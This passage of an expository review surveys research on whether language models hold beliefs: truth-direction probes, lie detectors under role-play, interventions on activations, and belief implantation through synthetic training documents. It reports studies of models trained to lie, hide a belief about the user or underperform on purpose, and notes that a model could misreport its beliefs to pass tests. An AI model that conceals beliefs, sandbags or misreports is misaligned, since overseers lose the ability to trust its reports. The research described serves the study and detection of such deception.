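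*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the truth of what a model reads, because the researchers supplied the answers themselves. They computed each direction as the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. In two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the directions for school science, high-school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly orthogonal (cosines between −0.15 and 0.15), though a third model showed partial alignment. The science direction helped on other factual subjects but not on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people into common misconceptions. One would expect this if the direction partly tracked how familiar or plausible an answer sounds. These results may not hold for larger models, since capability appears to affect transfer.

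### A change of speaker or motive

A decoding rule that works for every subject might still fail when the model plays a character or has a reason to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) prompted three models to play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The study collected 8,916 responses, pairing each false in-character answer with a correct answer from the ordinary assistant. It defined a model's default belief as the view the assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie, then tested whether eight existing probes would mark the characters' answers as false by that measure.

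On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers followed a prompt to play a character and none of the true ones did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also tested whether the probes ranked true answers above obedient ones. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank a correct answer in round brackets above a wrong one in square brackets. The table shows the AUROC of four of the older probes and of a new one that von Klinski and colleagues developed.

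| Training material for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

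The older probes had evidently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions as well as whether it was true, since in most training data the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No" where the correct answer was yes. The new probe's average AUROC across the characters stayed at 0.90 or above in all three models, although its AUROC for the wizard in Gemma 3 27B was only 0.69.

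This is encouraging for uniformity, because it suggests that a single direction can keep working during role-play and that poor training data caused many of the earlier failures. The perfect score against obedience is less surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to separate the two. They also discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so the test cannot show whether the new probe tracks the model's default beliefs or the facts.

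Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, studied models that lie because of their training. To score a lie detector, researchers need to know that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of this for most of the models in earlier tests. They trained 13 models of seven types, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. One type assumes that the user is a woman and chooses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

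The researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also checked whether two of the beliefs affected how the models behaved on unfamiliar tasks. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60 or 78 per cent of cases, depending on the base model. Those trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94 per cent of cases. This is reasonable evidence of belief but not proof, because the training data included written reasoning of the same kind.

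Two probes that had worked well on lies induced by a prompt did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other, the "Did you lie?" probe devised by Cooney and colleagues. Chance is 0.5. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, fell less, to 0.75 for both, so the directions still carried some information but the cut-offs no longer suited the new models. A decoding rule includes its cut-off, so this is still a failure of uniformity, though a milder one than the 0.52 suggests.

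A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Their result is only indirect evidence about uniformity, because these probes are meant to detect signs of lying, and a model could represent truth in one consistent way without also marking its own statements as lies.

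### Beliefs that depend on the context

A uniformity requirement may be too strict, since human beliefs may not be uniform either. Friedman and Duede (2026) raise this possibility against research with probes in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, drawing on philosophical work about fragmented minds. Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that a person's behaviour depends on both what information the person has and the conditions under which it is accessible. For example, someone may use a word fluently in conversation but be unable to find it for a crossword. In the published version of the paper, they represent a mental state by an "access table", which assigns a body of information to each purpose. Elga and Rayo (2021) apply the idea to degrees of belief in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, giving one mind a family of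 credence functions, each tied to its own conditions of choice.

A language model could be fragmented in this way, with one set of beliefs as an assistant and another as a flat-earther. This would violate uniformity only if the two sets required different decoding rules. If the same direction marked "the Earth is flat" as false in one context and true in the other, one rule would read both sets correctly. A probe that follows the character's view might therefore be reading a real but local belief, which von Klinski and colleagues would score as an error because they measure against the default belief. However, fragmentation is a poor explanation of the obedience test, because a request for square brackets gives the model no reason to believe that 7 + 6 is 11.

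Friedman and Duede also suggest that a model might accept a claim without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence for a trial. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. They doubt that probes are fine-grained enough to tell the two apart, and propose observing behaviour while changing the stakes and the evidence. Probes could help with this experiment, but researchers would first need a decoding rule they trusted in every condition.

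Herrmann and Levinstein concede part of the objection. If a model tracked truth with different mechanisms for different subjects, they would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Their standard therefore doesn't rule out such models altogether, but whether a model meets it depends partly on the interpreter. A model could come to satisfy uniformity without changing, simply because researchers had worked out which mechanism handles which subject.

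## Use: does the model act on the representation?

A probe could meet the other three standards even if the information it reads has no effect on what the model writes. The use standard excludes such cases. To test it, researchers have to study the model's behaviour as well as the probe's outputs.

### Signals that do nothing

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the problem with Othello-GPT, a language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data did not include the rules or describe the board, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to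 work out the board from that list. Alternatively, the model might have tracked the board in one part of its activations while the probe read it from another part that the model did not use.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by intervening on the model's activations. They change the part of the activation that the probe relies on, so that the probe reads a black square on the Othello board as white, and let the model finish its computation. If its next moves fit the altered board, as Othello-GPT's did, the model was using what the probe had found.

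Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a similar test for a belief. The prompt describes someone who is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the truth direction towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection, this is evidence that it was relying on the representation. That answer makes sense for someone who thinks umbrellas do not work. A recommendation to take the apple would be weaker evidence, since almost any damage to the model could produce a bad answer.

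In 2023, Jacqueline Harding had already proposed three criteria for when a probe has found a model's representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's criteria of information and use with their own criteria of accuracy and use. They consider misrepresentation redundant for belief, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Their other two criteria, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in Harding's.

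### Interventions on truth directions

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) provided early evidence that models use a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark first located the activations that affected the model's answer. Their prompt gave two statements about cities labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", then copied activations from that run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time. The model's answer moved towards TRUE when they copied activations at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. They considered the end of the statement the most likely place for a representation of the whole statement's truth.

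They then trained probes on one subject and used the resulting directions to intervene on another. For example, they took a direction from statements about cities and added it to the activations for false statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE, averaged over many statements. The size of the effect is

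(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements before it) / (D for true statements − D for false statements before the change).

A score of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. Marks and Tegmark also subtracted the direction from true statements and scored the result the same way. The first three rows of the table are for probes trained on statements about cities and their negations.

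| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference between the average true and false activations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Difference between the averages for likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

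The three kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model their directions had very different effects. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found. Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression may tilt its direction to avoid interference from an unrelated feature, which helps it separate true sentences from false ones but moves its direction away from the one the model uses.

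The last row is harder to explain. That direction came from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Across subjects, it separated true statements from false ones poorly, but adding it to false statements still had an effect of about 0.7 in both models. Marks and Tegmark could not fully account for this, though truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements. So an intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing that the direction represents truth. Labelling statements TRUE or FALSE is also a narrow use of a belief. To recommend an umbrella, by contrast, a model has to combine a belief about umbrellas with the aim of staying dry.

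A state can have a large effect on the answer without being the model's own belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. The study found that one part of the activation holds the colour in both cases, and a separate mechanism selects whether the answer concerns Anna's belief or reality. When the researchers swapped the contents of that part between the two questions, the answer moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the other colour in three models. A probe that read only this part would detect a colour the model uses, but would not show whether the model attributes it to Anna or to the world.

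In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards together. They trained probes on activations and on single attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models distinguished strongly between true and false sentences, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, a version of the view that what a state does makes it a belief. This is the most direct support so far for belief-like representations. However, to meet the standard of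 use, the change in behaviour must be one that a belief would produce, as well as being reliable.

### The same belief with different aims

The change to expect from an edit is fairly easy to state when the property is grammatical. After "People", a model should predict "are" rather than "is", and editing the plural to a singular should switch the prediction. With beliefs, the right change depends on the model's goal. Suppose a traveller asks which of two bridges is open, and the model believes that only the south bridge is. A truthful model will recommend the south bridge and a deceptive one the north bridge. If researchers reverse the belief, each model will switch bridges. Both are using the belief properly, but the same edit has opposite effects on what they write.

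Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more general sign of use, that a model should get better at its task when true beliefs replace its false ones. This should hold even when the task is to deceive, because a deceiver also benefits from knowing the truth. But researchers need to know what the task is to apply this test, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought that nobody understood any model's overall workings well enough to test use comprehensively.

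Goldstein and Levinstein also find the evidence mixed. They see strong evidence that language models have internal representations that affect their output. But nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. They think the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal. Models' behaviour in games suggests that the outputs might be that stable, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not consider it decisive.

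### Inferring beliefs from decisions

Researchers can also test use without knowing what a model wants. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) present their method as a way to apply the use standard. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should contain all the information about whether the patient has the condition that went into the decision. Learning the decision should then not help an observer who already knows the stated probability to predict whether the patient has the condition.

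Suppose a model rates 100 patients at 30 per cent risk of illness, and 30 of them are in fact ill. It orders tests for 24 of the 30 who are ill and 28 of the 70 who are well. Of the 52 patients it tests, 46 per cent are ill, compared with 12.5 per cent of the 48 it does not test. The model fails because some sign of illness must have affected its decisions but not its reported risks. If it had ordered tests for a random half of the ill patients and a random half of the well ones, its decisions would have been odd, but it would have passed.

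This reasoning assumes that the model's preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. A model that preferred to test older patients, who were ill more often, could produce the same numbers. Yamin and colleagues treat such a preference as part of the belief, because behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

They also require beliefs to guide action. As the model's stated probability that a patient is ill rises, its choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. They prove that if a model meets both requirements, its reports and decisions match those of some roughly rational agent who actually holds the stated beliefs. The proof does not require knowing the agent's preferences.

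The study covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. It tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases for each condition. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the decision carried some information that the stated probability lacked. To measure this, Yamin and colleagues compared forecasts of the patient's condition made with and without knowledge of the decision. In the invented example, knowing the decision would reduce the squared error by about 13 per cent. The average reduction was about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, though these estimates are rough. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated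 probability rose, and only one combination clearly violated the requirement.

Use and coherence need separate tests, because models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily have more coherent beliefs. Coherence requires, for example, that a patient's probability of illness equal the average of the probabilities with and without a further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models often broke this rule. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

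Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for each case rather than assume that any single answer states the belief. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three outputs were probability judgements and 13 were decisions. Some decision prompts put the same choice in different terms. For example, a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it does not is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/3. Other prompts gave that threshold directly, or specified that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm.

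Smolin and Wilder used some of the outputs to infer one number between 0 and 1 for each case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other outputs. They required the probability of each action to rise steadily with the number, so that it could not encode arbitrary behaviour. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second inferred number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the inferred belief.

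The predictions for the most capable models remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder changed both the domain and the description of the decision at once. This is good evidence that something like a degree of belief organises these models' decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent.

Both studies infer a belief without locating it inside the model, so they do not show that a belief-like representation exists. Intervening on a truth direction could connect the behavioural evidence to an internal representation. If pushing an activation towards falsity lowered the stated probability and changed the model's bets and other decisions to match, researchers would have good reason to think they had found the belief behind them. Stating the payoffs in the prompts, as these studies do, would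 also reduce uncertainty about the model's aims, at least for models that follow instructions well.

### Belief or acceptance

A model could also base its decisions on claims it accepts without believing, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence. Friedman and Duede point out that accepted claims also guide action, can occur in many subjects and have to fit together to some extent. A representation of what a model accepts could therefore satisfy much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require. Intervening on the representation might not show whether the model believes a claim or only accepts it, since changing what the lawyer accepts would change the closing speech too.

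Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study behaviour first, following an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields and adjust them to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They did not realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, the wording of the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They would still use internal methods, but expect them to provide the smaller part of the explanation.

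An experiment by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, bears on this objection, although they did not frame it in terms of acceptance and the connection is an inference. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time, such as that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. They either stated the claim in a persuasive prompt or trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They also tried editing the model's parameters directly, but this worked poorly.

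Both prompted and document-trained models generally acted on the claims, for example when they wrote software for an oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. But prompted models often gave the claims up when Slocum and colleagues told them to rely on common sense and say what they really believed, or confronted them with counterarguments over four turns of debate. Document-trained models mostly kept the claims under the same challenges, except for some blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Their behaviour looks more like belief, while that of the prompted models looks more like acceptance.

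Evidence from inside the models partly supports Friedman and Duede. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the false claims as true whether the claims were introduced through prompts or training documents, so these probes did not detect the difference that the challenges revealed. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model to find any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified the prompted claims as false, but they also identified most of the claims from training documents as false, missing only the most plausible. This does not prove that the model disbelieved the claims, because the probes may have detected quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

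Other internal methods may be better at distinguishing belief from acceptance. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false claims in the prompts of Qwen3-8B. When the ordinary model went along with a claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often when the ordinary model processed a false claim than when the prompt contained no claim. Both results suggest that the model accepted the claims rather than believed them.

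Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in the prompt each time. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that used the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent, and the internal signs of falsity largely disappeared. The trained model still gave up its claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single claim. After a further round of training that rewarded the model for using claims without naming their source, its failure to name the source was weaker evidence of belief.
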